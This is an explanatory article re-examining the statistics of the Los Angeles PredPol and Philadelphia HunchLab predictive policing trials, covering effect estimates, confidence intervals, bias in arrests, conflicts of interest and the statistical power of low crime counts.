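The slopes are too imprecise to support this. The gap between them is 5.1 crimes per 10,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 6.7. If the two slopes were identical, a gap at least this large would occur more than 40% of the time. The algorithm's slope differs significantly from zero and the analysts' does not, but that does not mean the two differ from each other. Three years later, two of the original researchers co-wrote *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which acknowledged that the estimates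 were not precise enough to conclude that the algorithm had reduced crime more than the analysts had. The algorithm's slope alone is consistent with anything from a 1% to a 14% fall in crime.

The regression also contains an inconsistency. If no officer enters a box, expected crime should be the same whether the algorithm or the analysts drew the map. But the fitted values for days without patrols are higher for the algorithm in every division: 6.79 against 6.60 in Foothill, 9.35 against 9.20 in North Hollywood, and 9.12 against 8.79 in Southwest. At average patrol levels, the slopes imply that officers prevented 0.60 crimes a day with the algorithm's map and 0.26 with the analysts', a difference of 0.35. The algorithm's higher fitted values without patrols offset 0.22 of that, leaving it a net advantage of about an eighth of a crime a day, or 1.5%.

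The claimed effect is also large compared with the crime in the boxes. Preventing 4.3 crimes a week over Southwest's 117 algorithm days would mean preventing about 72 crimes. Judging by the accuracy test, the boxes would have contained only about 46 crimes without patrols, and they still contained 38 with them. Most of the prevented crimes would therefore have been elsewhere in the division. The researchers suggest that an offender who sees a patrol car may lie low for a few hours and commit no crime anywhere during that time. This is possible, and studies of hot spots policing have found crime falling in nearby streets, but the trial did not test whether it happened here.

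The projected savings from the software depend on the same slope. Mohler and colleagues projected that using the algorithm throughout Los Angeles would save $17.3 million a year in the costs of crime to victims, police, courts and offenders. This figure is also a comparison with no patrols, and it does not subtract the cost of the patrol time. They projected savings of $8.2 million for the analysts' maps.

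### Algorithm days against analyst days

The lottery allows a simpler comparison of crime on algorithm days with crime on analyst days. Brantingham and his co-authors describe this difference as the trial's outcome of interest, but the 2015 paper bases its conclusions about crime on the regression. The paper also publishes the totals needed for the simpler comparison.

| Division | Algorithm days | Crimes | Crimes per day | Analyst days | Crimes | Crimes per day |
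|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 346 | 5.58 | 62 | 347 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 611 | 8.73 | 82 | 732 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 117 | 981 | 8.38 | 117 | 986 | 8.43 |

The crime counts come from the paper, and the daily rates and everything that follows are calculated from them. The 986 for Southwest comes from the accuracy test. The paper's results for patrolled boxes give 936, but they leave out shifts for which the analyst drew fewer than twenty boxes. Using 936 would make the algorithm look worse than it was.

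If crime rates had been the same on algorithm days as on analyst days, there would have been 347 crimes on algorithm days in Foothill, 625 in North Hollywood (732 × 70 ÷ 82) and 986 in Southwest, or 1,958 in all. There were 1,938, 1% fewer.

The standard error of that difference is about 3 percentage points if crimes occur independently, and probably somewhat larger in reality because crimes cluster. Two standard errors either way give a range from about 7% fewer crimes on algorithm days to about 5% more.

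This intention-to-treat comparison makes it unlikely that the algorithm cut crime by 7.4% compared with the analysts. The 7.4% originally meant the effect of patrols compared with no patrols, which this comparison cannot test because the trial had no group of days without patrols. The algorithm may still have had a modest advantage over the analysts. The regression implies about 4 percentage points (7.4 minus 3.5), which is well within the range, but detecting an advantage that small with the usual 80% power would have taken about five times as many days.

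The first week's results were a poor guide to the outcome of the trial. In November 2011, KALW reported that Sean Malinowski of the Los Angeles police, later one of the paper's authors, had announced 30 property crimes in the first week, half as many as in the same week a year earlier. He said he would wait six months before judging the programme. Foothill went on to average about 39 target crimes a week over the test days. By the end of the trial, the division had 346 crimes on algorithm days and 347 on analyst days.

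Patrolling the boxes may still reduce crime. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found signs of this in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. On 20 November 2019, the jurisdiction added home and commercial burglary to the crimes on which PredPol based its predictions, which changed the boxes it chose. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes but no longer sent them to officers. Jabri compared boxes that officers had received with similar ones that they had not, adjusting for each box's recent crimes. Serious crime was about 30% lower in the boxes that officers received, at roughly 6 crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift instead of 9. It was also 19% lower in a wider area that included the eight surrounding boxes, so offenders do not seem to have moved to neighbouring boxes.

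Jabri's study was not a randomised trial, and Jabri had no data on where officers actually went. It compares boxes that officers were told to patrol with boxes they were not, so it cannot show whether an analyst's boxes would have done as well. But it helps explain the Los Angeles result, because it shows how an effect that is large inside the boxes can be almost undetectable in the total for a whole police division. Each district in the study had 24 boxes per shift, so three fewer crimes per 1,000 boxes is one crime prevented in about 14 shifts, or one in about nine if the surrounding boxes are counted.

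### When yesterday's patrols affect today's crime

If an officer parks outside a row of shops on Monday and thieves stay away until Wednesday, Monday's map also reduces crime on Tuesday, when officers may have been using the other map.

Mohler and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They cite evidence that a patrol's effect lasts only about two hours, and argue that because the draw was random, each kind of day was equally likely to follow the other, so any contamination affected both equally. That is correct, but contamination is still a problem when it is equal.

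Suppose that using the algorithm's map for a day prevents 0.6 crimes that day, using the analyst's map prevents 0.3, and half of each benefit recurs the next day. On average, the previous day's map then prevents about 0.23 crimes on both algorithm days and analyst days, so this effect cancels out when the researchers compare them. The trial would correctly measure a same-day difference of 0.3 crimes. But a department that used the algorithm every day would prevent 0.9 crimes a day, compared with 0.45 with the analyst's maps. The algorithm's true advantage would be 0.45 crimes a day, so the trial would underestimate it by a third.

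Carry-over can also make the software look better than it is. If half of the thieves whom patrols deter come back the next day, the true advantage in this example is 0.15, and the trial's estimate would be twice that. The size and direction of any bias from carry-over in Los Angeles are unknown. The researchers suggest that future trials could switch maps every week or leave buffer days between conditions, but such trials would have to run longer.

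A small carry-over of either kind would not change the main result much. The measured difference was 1%, and even twice that would be far smaller than the sampling error.

### The company behind the algorithm

According to the paper's disclosure, Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and they and three other authors held stock in it. The manuscript version lists those three as members of the company's board of advisors. The remaining two authors worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police, so every author had a tie to either the company or a police force in the trial. Jabri dates PredPol's founding to 2012, during the trial.

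The conflict of interest does not make the data wrong. The paper includes the crime totals that undermine its headline figure, and the lottery and the blinding of officers both limited the scope for favouring the software. The conflict matters more for choices that the lottery did not constrain, above all presenting a regression slope as the effect on crime. The data do not show that patrols using the algorithm's forecasts worked and those using the analysts' predictions did not, but a reader would naturally conclude this from the abstract. It reports that the first kind of patrol led to a 7.4% reduction and that the second had no significant effect.

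The arrest study in which Brantingham and Mohler conceded the imprecision tested only whether the software changed the pattern of arrests. It followed a 2016 study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed Oakland drug arrests into the same kind of algorithm and found that it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues checked the arrest records of the Los Angeles trial, where the algorithm had used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. They found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, or in total arrests in any division. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 102 to 208 in Southwest, for example. The researchers attribute this to the higher crime in the algorithm's boxes, where arrests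 per reported crime were similar or lower. According to The Markup (2021), the founders' point was that their software was no worse than policing without an algorithm, which leaves open whether the existing pattern was fair. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that the result would hold elsewhere. Jabri found that sending officers to PredPol boxes widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violence and in traffic incidents. Jabri compared boxes that officers were and were not told to patrol, while the Los Angeles study compared two ways of choosing boxes, so both findings could be right. PredPol's founders have accepted part of the criticism. In *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, Mohler, Raje and colleagues acknowledge that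 such models can amplify biased arrest data.

The University of California's *Crime is no match for math* reports that the Los Angeles police adopted an algorithm-based program in 19 of their 21 divisions because of the method's success. According to the R Street Institute, the department's inspector general later concluded that there was too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime, and the department dropped it in 2020. Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica, and its clients have since passed to SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, which includes crime forecasts in a larger package of police software.

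In 2023, an analysis of about 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime. The match rate was so low partly because the analysis counted predictions one box at a time. About 99 in 100 boxes in the Southwest test were also empty, although the algorithm caught more than twice as much crime there as the analyst did.

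## Philadelphia, 2015 to 2016: three ways of patrolling HunchLab's predictions

The Philadelphia trial, which ran from June 2015 to January 2016, compared three ways of responding to HunchLab's predictions: mentioning the predicted areas at roll call, sending a marked patrol car, and sending plain-clothes officers in an unmarked car. In Los Angeles, commanders had sent officers to the predicted areas and let them decide what to do there. Ratcliffe and colleagues assumed that forecasting software could predict crime better than chance. Property crime in and around the predicted areas was 31% lower with marked cars than in the control districts. The estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could have been a large fall or a large rise, but the researchers still think marked cars probably worked.

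### How HunchLab scored the city

Azavea, a Philadelphia software company, created HunchLab. According to Azavea's *Why We Sold HunchLab*, the company's founder had helped build the police department's crime mapping unit, and HunchLab began as an early warning system for sudden local rises in crime. In 2013 Azavea developed a new forecasting method for HunchLab that could combine many kinds of data.

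Unlike PredPol, HunchLab could use almost any data with a location or a date. In the trial it used counts of past crime over six periods, from 28 days to a year. It also used counts over the last 3, 7 and 14 days to capture near repeats, the short-lived rise in risk that PredPol models as aftershocks. The other inputs were zoning, distance to places such as hospitals and schools, census figures such as median income and rent, and calendar data. It did not use data on weather or special events.

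HunchLab's statistical method is called gradient boosting. Azavea's *NYPD Predictive Policing Questionnaire Response*, a set of answers to the New York police, gives the steps:

1. The program turns several years of records into training examples. Each example is one cell in one period, with the values of all the variables and whether a crime happened. A whole city yields many millions of them.
2. It takes a random portion of the examples and builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates examples with crimes from those without. The first question might be whether the cell had a crime in the past year. For cells that did, the next might be whether it had one in the past week.
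3. It takes another random portion and builds a second tree to predict the first tree's errors. It repeats this several hundred times, giving more weight to the examples that it keeps getting wrong.
4. It decides how many trees to keep. Too many would fit accidents in the old data that will not recur. The program therefore rebuilds the model several times, each time holding back some of the examples, and checks how many trees predict the held-back examples best. If the best number is 53 out of 100, the final model uses 53.
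5. The trees give the probability of at least one crime. A second regression converts this into an expected number of crimes and corrects consistent errors, such as predicting slightly too much crime on Tuesdays.

Decision trees can pick up combinations that a sum of risk factors would miss, such as assaults near bars on Friday evenings. The forecasts are still very small numbers. Azavea gives the example of 0.05 burglaries in a cell, and told the New York police that no crime is almost always the more likely outcome for a small cell over a short period. The forecasts are useful for ranking cells, and HunchLab flags the highest-ranked ones.

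HunchLab built a separate model for each type of crime in Philadelphia. Nobody knows which variables mattered most, because the log files that recorded each variable's influence were no longer available after Azavea sold the product in 2018. The models may have relied mostly on the past year's crime, in which case the grids would have been close to an ordinary hot spot map.

### Three grids for every district

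According to Azavea's *HunchLab* (2014), the program normally estimates how much crime each area has per unit of patrol effort, then picks as many of the top areas as the available cars can cover. A high-crime district could therefore get many mission grids and a quiet one none.

The researchers changed HunchLab in two ways for the trial. It had to flag exactly three 500-foot grids in every district each day, whatever the level of crime. It also had to rotate the top grids with a little randomness, because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same places was boring. Both changes made the forecasts less accurate. Ratcliffe and colleagues think the software would almost certainly do better without them, so the trial is a poor test of HunchLab itself.

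The researchers measured accuracy only in the control districts, where patrols could not distort it. On about 40% of the daytime shifts in the property crime phase, no property crime occurred anywhere in the district, so the software had nothing to predict. Taylor and Ratcliffe report that at least one property crime occurred in the three grids on 15 of 450 control shifts (3.3%).

The average predictive accuracy index of the grids ranged from 8 to 25 across the five control districts. These are averages of daily values, leaving out days without crime. The three grids covered about 1% of a typical district, so on a day with one crime, the index was about 100 if the crime fell in a grid and zero if it didn't. The standard deviations are about twice the averages, so the averages, though high, are weak evidence of how well the software did.

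### Four kinds of district

Philadelphia had 22 police districts. The researchers left out the airport and, in each phase, the district with the least crime. They ranked the other twenty and divided them into five blocks of four, and a lottery within each block assigned one district to each of these conditions:

- In control districts, officers could not log in to the software and worked as usual.
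- In awareness districts, officers heard at roll call where the three grids were and were asked to pay attention to them when they could.
- In marked car districts, officers also heard about the grids at roll call, and one marked car, usually with two uniformed officers, patrolled only the grids.
- Unmarked car districts had the same arrangement with an unmarked car, often with plain-clothes officers. The idea was to catch offenders in the act, whereas a marked car was supposed to put them off.

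Officers in the dedicated cars did not answer ordinary emergency calls from outside their grids, but they could leave to back up a colleague who asked for help.

The first phase began on 1 June 2015 and covered burglary, vehicle theft and theft from vehicles, with cars patrolling from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The trial paper gives the last day as 25 August, but the catalogue entry for the archived data, *Policing Predicted Crime Areas* (Ratcliffe and Taylor, 2025), gives 29 August, which matches the 90 days that both sources report. The department then paused the trial for Pope Francis's visit in late September, which also gave crime patterns time to return to normal. After a new lottery, the second phase covered homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. It ran for 92 days, from 1 November 2015 to 31 January 2016.

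The department got no extra cars for the trial. Each marked car came out of the district's general patrol, and the unmarked ones normally belonged to covert units such as the drug squad. Dedicating cars to the grids therefore took some capacity from elsewhere. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed responses to calls or affected crime in other parts of the district, but they did not measure either effect.

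### From grids to district-weeks

The researchers had planned to count crimes only in the three grids, but changed their minds after riding with the officers. A grid is little more than a city block, and many Philadelphia streets are one-way, so a car patrolling a grid has to keep leaving and re-entering it. Some of the grids were also close together, and officers drove back and forth between them.

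The researchers defined the treatment area as the predicted grid cells plus the eight cells around each one. Three predicted cells and their neighbours make at most 27 cells, but because some overlapped, the average was about 21 a day, or roughly 7% of a district.

The researchers changed what the trial counted after it had begun, but they do not seem to have picked the version that favoured their treatment. In the grids alone, a property crime occurred on 6 of the 450 marked car shifts, compared with 15 in the control districts, a fall of 60%. The fall in the wider area was about half as large. This would be expected if patrols mostly affect the streets they drive along, because six-sevenths of the treatment area was outside the grids.

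Even the wider areas had few crimes. In the five control districts, 68 property crimes occurred in the treatment areas over the whole phase, so most shifts had none. To avoid modelling long runs of zeros, the researchers combined the daily counts into weekly totals. Each phase lasted 14 weeks, which gave 280 district-weeks across the 20 districts. An average control district had about one property crime a week in its treatment area.

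The lottery still assigned only twenty districts, five to each condition. The researchers allowed for this by giving each district its own underlying level of crime in the model. The model also adjusts for the number of cells in the treatment area that week, but not for how much crime the district had before the trial.

### Riding with the officers

The trial's only published measure of dosage comes from the 101 ride-alongs, 79 in the property crime phase and 22 in the violent crime phase. The researchers picked the shifts at random. Every 15 minutes, an observer in the back seat recorded the car's main activity from a list of eight, such as driving inside the grids, sitting at the station or attending an incident elsewhere.

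At least half of the observed cars were in their grids for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. Officers tended to reach the grids early in the shift during the property crime phase, and to patrol them more towards the end during the violent crime phase.

These figures combine marked and unmarked cars, so we can't tell whether the marked cars did better because they spent longer in the grids. No researchers rode along in the awareness districts, where the announcement at roll call may have changed nothing. Officers with a researcher in the car may also have followed the plan more closely than usual.

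The observers also took notes on what officers said. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019), in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, report that the department tolerated the research without enthusiasm. Some officers were angry at having to ignore calls while their colleagues were overloaded, and early on many did not realise they were allowed to back up other officers. One supervisor said headquarters had promised cars and overtime that never arrived.

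Officers also doubted the forecasts. Two complained that a recent killing had happened about a block outside a grid and that the grids had not moved afterwards. Yet officers generally accepted the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same data. Some liked the assignment because it took them down streets they had never patrolled and gave them time to talk to residents.

The researchers knew of no case in which officers in a grid came across a crime of the predicted type in progress. This is unsurprising because such a crime occurred in the control districts' grids on only one daytime shift in thirty.

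### Crime during the patrols

The table compares each treatment with the control districts. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means less crime. For violent crime, the published intervals are for the odds of having at least one crime in a week, so the table gives both the count ratio and the odds ratio.

| Treatment | Property crimes, count ratio (95% interval) | Violent crimes, count ratio | Any violent crime in the week, odds ratio (95% interval) |
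|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 1.11 (0.43 to 2.75) | 1.56 | 1.62 (0.52 to 5.48) |
| Marked car | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) | 1.24 | 1.40 (0.43 to 4.52) |
| Unmarked car | 1.13 (0.43 to 2.84) | 1.04 | 0.95 (0.28 to 3.12) |

Only the marked car result for property crime looks like a benefit, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and nor was any other result in the table.

The 31% fall is also small in absolute terms. Ratcliffe's project page, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2025), puts it at three crimes per district over three months. That is one crime prevented for every 30 shifts by a dedicated car. According to the page's estimate, running such a car every day in all 21 districts outside the airport would prevent 256 property crimes a year. That is about 0.5% of the total at Philadelphia's 2015 crime rate.

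Violent crime was nominally higher in the awareness and marked car districts than in the control districts, which had only 24 violent crimes in their treatment areas during the entire phase. An increase of 56% on that base is about 13 crimes across five districts and three months. Ratcliffe and colleagues could think of no theoretical reason why the patrols would increase violent crime, and they warn against reading much into such small numbers.

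The unmarked cars may have been less discreet than planned. Police officers told the observers that some had been "burned", meaning that residents had recognised them as police cars. The department used the same few makes and models for its unmarked vehicles, and a car that drives around the same few blocks for hours is easy to notice. A car that potential offenders recognised should have deterred them somewhat as a marked car would.

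Ratcliffe and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of any effect from unmarked cars. Either the cars stayed undercover and surveillance did not reduce crime, or residents recognised them and this did not deter anyone. Both may have happened in different places. The trial cannot establish that marked cars did better than unmarked ones, because the intervals for the two overlap almost completely and a gap of that size between two groups of five districts could easily be due to chance.

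### Crime after the cars left

Burglars might wait until a patrol shift ends, so the researchers also counted crimes in the treatment areas during the next eight hours, which for property crime were 4 p.m. to midnight. In the marked car districts, 40% fewer of these periods had a property crime than in the control districts (p = 0.07), which the researchers interpreted as a diffusion of benefits. In the violent crime phase, crime in the next eight hours was nominally higher under all three treatments, but the baseline was very low.

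Oddly, the apparent effect was larger after the patrols than during them. On the same measure, whether a crime occurred, the fall during the patrols was 28%.

One possible reason is that the police data record when someone reported a property crime, which may be long after it happened. A resident whose house was burgled at noon may find out and call the police at six, so some crimes prevented by a daytime patrol would otherwise have been counted in the evening. Some thefts reported in the morning would have happened overnight, when no car was there to prevent them.

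The other possibility is that the treatment areas in the five marked car districts happened to be quieter that summer, day and evening, regardless of what the police did. Adjusting for crime before the trial would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published model does not. Other researchers can apply to use the trial's daily crime counts, which Ratcliffe and Taylor have archived, but the files cover only the trial's two phases.

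The researchers could not test separately whether crime moved to the cells next to the grids, because they had included those cells in the treatment area. If a theft moved from a grid to a neighbouring cell, their figures would show no change.

### Is a 31% fall a finding?

Ratcliffe and colleagues describe the 31% as a substantive result, though not a statistically significant one. They argue that significance is the wrong test when there is so little crime to prevent. With one property crime a week in each treatment area, the floor effect would hide almost any benefit. Taylor and Ratcliffe later calculated that the trial had little chance of detecting even a 60% fall, so a non-significant result was likely whether or not the patrols worked.

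They also give reasons to believe the fall was real. It occurred with the most visible of the three treatments, as deterrence theory would predict. They also cite interviews in which Summers and Rossmo asked more than 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past in a short time. Of these, 23% said they would give up for the day. Another 63% said they would go elsewhere or wait, which suggests that patrols reduce crime on the streets they cover but not necessarily overall.

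The evidence for an effect on whole districts is weaker. The reductions were probably too small to affect district totals, according to the trial paper's abstract. Later the same year, Taylor and Ratcliffe argued from a graph that the marked cars probably did reduce crime across their districts. They had plotted weekly property crime from 2014 to mid-2016 with two curves, one for the long-run trend and one for short-term changes. During the trial, the short-term curve dropped below the 95% band around the trend only in the marked car districts.

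They call this exploratory, with good reason. The drop began before the patrols did, which they attribute partly to the smoothing. The band also shows uncertainty about the long-run trend, so ordinary ups and downs can take the short-term curve outside it.

The size of the supposed effect is also a problem. According to Ratcliffe's project page, weekly property crime was 3 to 8% lower across the marked car districts than across the control districts. An average Philadelphia district had about 43 property crimes a week. If the comparison covers the whole day, even a 3% fall would mean about 17 fewer crimes per district during the trial, and the treatment area accounts for only three of them. The cars would have had to prevent several times as much crime outside their assigned areas as inside them. A chance difference between the two groups of districts seems more likely.

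The researchers used Bayesian models, which combine the data with starting assumptions and give a probability for each possible size of effect. They argue that ordinary confidence intervals are for generalising from a sample to a larger population. Their trial included nearly every district in the city, so there was no larger population to generalise to, and they wanted to know what happened in those districts in those months.

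Including every district still leaves the main uncertainty, which is whether the marked cars reduced crime. Crime in the marked car districts was 31% lower than in the control districts, but the cars' effect depends on how much crime those five districts would have had without them, which nobody observed. According to the researchers' model, underlying crime levels in the treatment areas typically varied between districts by a factor of about two. With five districts on each side, random assignment alone can easily produce a 31% gap.

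The Bayesian approach does not make the result much clearer. On the researchers' preferred interpretation, there is a 95% probability that the true effect of the marked cars was between a 73% fall in property crime and a 78% rise. An obvious objection is that an interval this wide does not support either a fall or a rise.

That goes slightly too far, because values in the interval are not all equally likely. The researchers report a two-tailed p-value of 0.21, but their estimate and its standard deviation imply about 0.44. The 0.21 appears to be one-tailed. If so, it is roughly the probability, under the model, that marked cars did not reduce property crime, and the probability that they did is about 79%.

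Odds of four to one are some evidence, but the trial tested three treatments in each of two phases, which gives six such comparisons. If no treatment had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one looking this favourable would be about three in four.

The p-value for the increase in violent crime in the awareness districts was 0.15, apparently calculated in the same way as the one for property crime in the marked car districts. Anyone who accepts a 79% probability that marked cars reduced property crime should therefore also accept a probability of about 85% that telling officers about the grids at roll call increased violent crime. Ratcliffe and colleagues dismiss the violent crime result because the counts were tiny and no theory explains it.

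They may well be right about both. Property crime counts were higher, though still low, and many earlier trials of hot spots policing found that visible patrols reduce crime in small areas. This is good reason to think the marked cars prevented some property crime in Philadelphia, but most of the evidence comes from the earlier trials, which chose their hot spots without HunchLab.

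## Why low crime counts defeat the statistics: Philadelphia re-examined

The property crime phase of the Philadelphia trial lasted only 90 days, partly because the police needed time to prepare for Pope Francis's visit. In their follow-up paper, "Was the Pope to Blame?", Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated whether a longer trial, more marked car districts, a much bigger city or larger patrol areas would have made the fall in crime detectable. They concluded that only larger areas would have. They are right that the trial had little chance of a significant result, but the trial's data suggest that larger areas would have helped much less than they calculated.

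### A 60% fall made of nine shifts

Taylor and Ratcliffe started from the 60% fall in the three mission grids alone. This fall is the difference between 15 and 6 shifts with a property crime, out of 450 shifts in five districts over three months.

Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If crimes occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. A group of districts that averages 15 crimes will typically have between 11 and 19, and one that averages 6 will typically have between 4 and 8.

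If the cars had no effect and the two groups of districts were otherwise alike, each of the 21 shifts with a crime was equally likely to be in either group. In 21 coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 comes up about 8% of the time. This calculation makes the evidence for an effect look stronger than it is, because the districts were not alike.

### How many crimes a trial needs

Researchers usually express an effect on crime as a ratio, such as 0.4 for a 60% fall, and work with its natural logarithm (ln). If the control group has x crimes and the treated group has y, the standard error of the log ratio is

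SE ≈ √(1/x + 1/y)

For counts of 15 and 6, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.48. The ratio is 0.4 and its log is −0.92, so the 95% interval runs from an 84% fall to a 3% rise.

The same formula gives the number of crimes a trial needs. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the true effect were exactly that size, luck would push the estimate below the threshold half the time. For 80% power the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. If the treatment multiplies crime by r, then y is r times x, and solving for x gives

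x ≈ 7.84 × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (ln r)²

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. The table applies this to falls of different sizes. The last column gives the time Philadelphia's five control districts would have taken to record that many property crimes in their treatment areas (the grids plus the cells around them), at the trial's rate of 68 in 90 days.

| True fall in crime | Crimes needed in the control group | Time needed in Philadelphia |
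|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33 | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 49 | 9 weeks |
| 31% | 140 | 6 months |
| 20% | 350 | 15 months |
| 10% | 1,490 | 5 years |
| 7.4% | 2,760 | 10 years |

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of crimes needed to detect it. The Philadelphia trial estimated that marked cars reduced crime by 31% in the treatment areas, but it had about half the crimes needed to detect a reduction of that size. The Los Angeles estimate was a 7.4% reduction, and even the 2,065 crimes there on analyst days would not have been enough to detect it.

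Some published rules of thumb give lower event counts because they leave out the extra 0.84 for 80% power. Wheeler (2024), in *Poisson designs and minimum detectable effects*, calculates that a trial needs about 166 events in each group to detect a 20% reduction. At that size, an observed 20% fall is only just significant, so the trial would miss a true 20% fall about half the time. For 80% power, the control group needs about 350 events.

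Wheeler's main point is that the precision of the estimate depends only on the total number of crimes. In a simulated example, a control area has 187 crimes over 20 periods and a treated area has 139. The standard error is 0.112 whether the analyst uses all 40 counts or only the two totals. Having 450 shifts per group in Philadelphia therefore added no precision beyond what the crimes on those shifts provided, and Ratcliffe and his colleagues lost no power by combining their daily counts into weekly ones.

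The same applies to space. A chart by the Bogotá hot spots team ranks trials by the number of places they included. Wheeler objected that researchers can cut a map into more pieces without creating more crimes. This is correct for the uncertainty that comes from the counts, but the number of places also matters for another reason, which turns out to be the larger problem in Philadelphia.

### Zeros and floors

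Crime counts can be overdispersed, meaning that their variance is larger than their average, which a Poisson distribution doesn't allow. This happens when one burglary makes another more likely, or when the underlying risk changes from week to week. Excess zeros are a special case, in which some places have no crime for a reason other than luck, such as having nothing to steal.

Overdispersion and excess zeros were not serious problems within Philadelphia's districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues estimated an overdispersion of 0.036, which adds less than 4% to the variance when a treatment area averages one crime a week. Weeks without crime were also about as common as expected under a Poisson distribution. Control areas averaged 0.97 property crimes a week, and a Poisson distribution with that average has no crimes in 38% of weeks. In the trial, a typical area had no property crime in 37 to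 40% of weeks.

Ordinary zeros still limit what a trial can find. If the control grids had 15 crimes in three months, this floor effect means that perfect patrols could have prevented only about 15 in the treated ones. Low counts also inflate percentages. In the eight hours after the violent crime patrols, a treatment area averaged 0.17 violent crimes a week, or about 12 across five districts over the whole phase. The increase of around 70% reported for some groups is therefore about eight crimes.

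Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues (2014) had run into the same problem in smaller cities. *The problem is not just sample size* re-examined a trial of a six-month police crackdown on disorder in three Californian cities. The trial included 110 street segments, half of them controls. The researchers had begun with one city, Redlands, but it was too small to have enough troubled segments that were not next to each other.

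Adding two more cities gave the trial more segments but not many more crimes on each. According to Taylor and Ratcliffe, it had less than 10% power to detect a reduction of one call to the police per segment, and less than 25% to detect a reduction of two. Calls about crime were 2.3% higher on the treated segments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hinkle and colleagues warned that when counts are low, random variation can hide a real difference between the groups, whatever the trial's calculated power.

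Three grids yield very few crimes in eight hours a day, even in a high-crime city like Philadelphia. In 2015 the city's rate of serious property crime was about a third higher than that of Los Angeles and 7% higher than Chicago's, which was supposed to make it a better place for a test.

### Why more days add little

Judging by the crime counts alone, the Pope's visit was the reason the trial was too short to detect a 31% fall. A trial of about six months, twice as long, would have recorded just enough crimes.

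The crimes in each group came from five districts, each with its own shops, car parks and commander, but this arithmetic treats them as if they came from one large area. If the lottery gives the marked cars to five districts that have less crime anyway, a longer trial only measures that difference more precisely. When outcomes within a district resemble each other, which statisticians call clustering, each extra day there adds less information than a day in a new district would.

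The earlier formula needs another term:

variance of the log ratio ≈ 1/x + 1/y + 2τ²/k

Here k is the number of districts in each group, and τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the districts' underlying crime levels on a log scale. The standard error is the square root of the total.

Ratcliffe and colleagues estimated τ² at 0.46 for property crime in the treatment areas, so two districts typically differed by a large factor. The clustering term is 2 × 0.46 ÷ 5, or 0.184. With 68 control crimes and 31% fewer in the marked car districts, the count terms total only 0.036. The sum is 0.220, which gives a standard error of 0.47, matching the figure from their own model.

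About five-sixths of the uncertainty therefore came from having only five districts in each group. Doubling the length of the trial would have halved the count terms and lowered the standard error from 0.47 to 0.45. Even a trial that ran forever would have had a standard error of 0.43 and needed a true fall of 70% for 80% power.

The estimate of τ² is uncertain because it comes from only twenty districts, and the model's range is 0.16 to 1.09. Even at 0.16, the clustering term is 0.064, nearly twice the count terms.

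### Four imaginary trials

Taylor and Ratcliffe tested four changes to the trial, assuming the 60% fall in the grids was the true effect. They estimated power in two ways.

The first was a standard formula that uses the number of districts and shifts, the two crime rates and a measure of clustering. The second was a simulation based on the trial's daily records. It took the ten control and awareness districts, where a crime had occurred in the grids on 4% of shifts, assigned some of them at random to an imaginary treatment, and lowered crime in those by 60%. The power is the share of 1,000 such runs in which a statistical test detected the change.

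The imaginary trials were these:

- The Pope stays at home and the trial runs for 180 days instead of 90.
- The researchers know in advance that marked cars are the best treatment and use them in 15 districts, with five as controls.
- Philadelphia grows to the size of London, about 4.6 times its real area, with 23 marked car districts and 23 control districts.
- The patrol areas are 5, 10 or 15 times larger, and the share of shifts with a crime rises by the same factor.

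| Design | Power by formula | Power by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As run | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Twice as long | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Marked cars in 15 districts | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| A city the size of London | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Areas 5 times larger | 0.36 | over 0.99 |
| Areas 10 times larger | 0.63 | over 0.99 |
| Areas 15 times larger | 0.85 | over 0.99 |

Only the larger areas reached the usual power target of 0.80 on their own. By the formula, some combinations did too, such as areas five times larger in a city the size of London, which would have had a power of 0.87.

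The two methods give similar results in the first four rows but very different results for areas 5 and 10 times larger, because they account for clustering in very different ways, neither of which works well.

The formula measures clustering by the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between districts. A value of about 0.136 reproduces the published figures. At that value, with 90 shifts per district, the 450 shifts in each group are equivalent to about 34 independent ones. Doubling the length to 180 shifts per district gives 900 shifts in each group, but these are equivalent to only about 36, so the formula shows almost no gain from a longer trial.

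But 0.136 looks much too high for such a rare event. It implies that nearly all the crimes in a group's grids would fall in a single district. The control districts' treatment areas had 11, 12, 22, 15 and 8 property crimes, a much more even spread than that. The formula therefore makes the trial look weaker than it was, and a longer trial look less helpful than it would have been.

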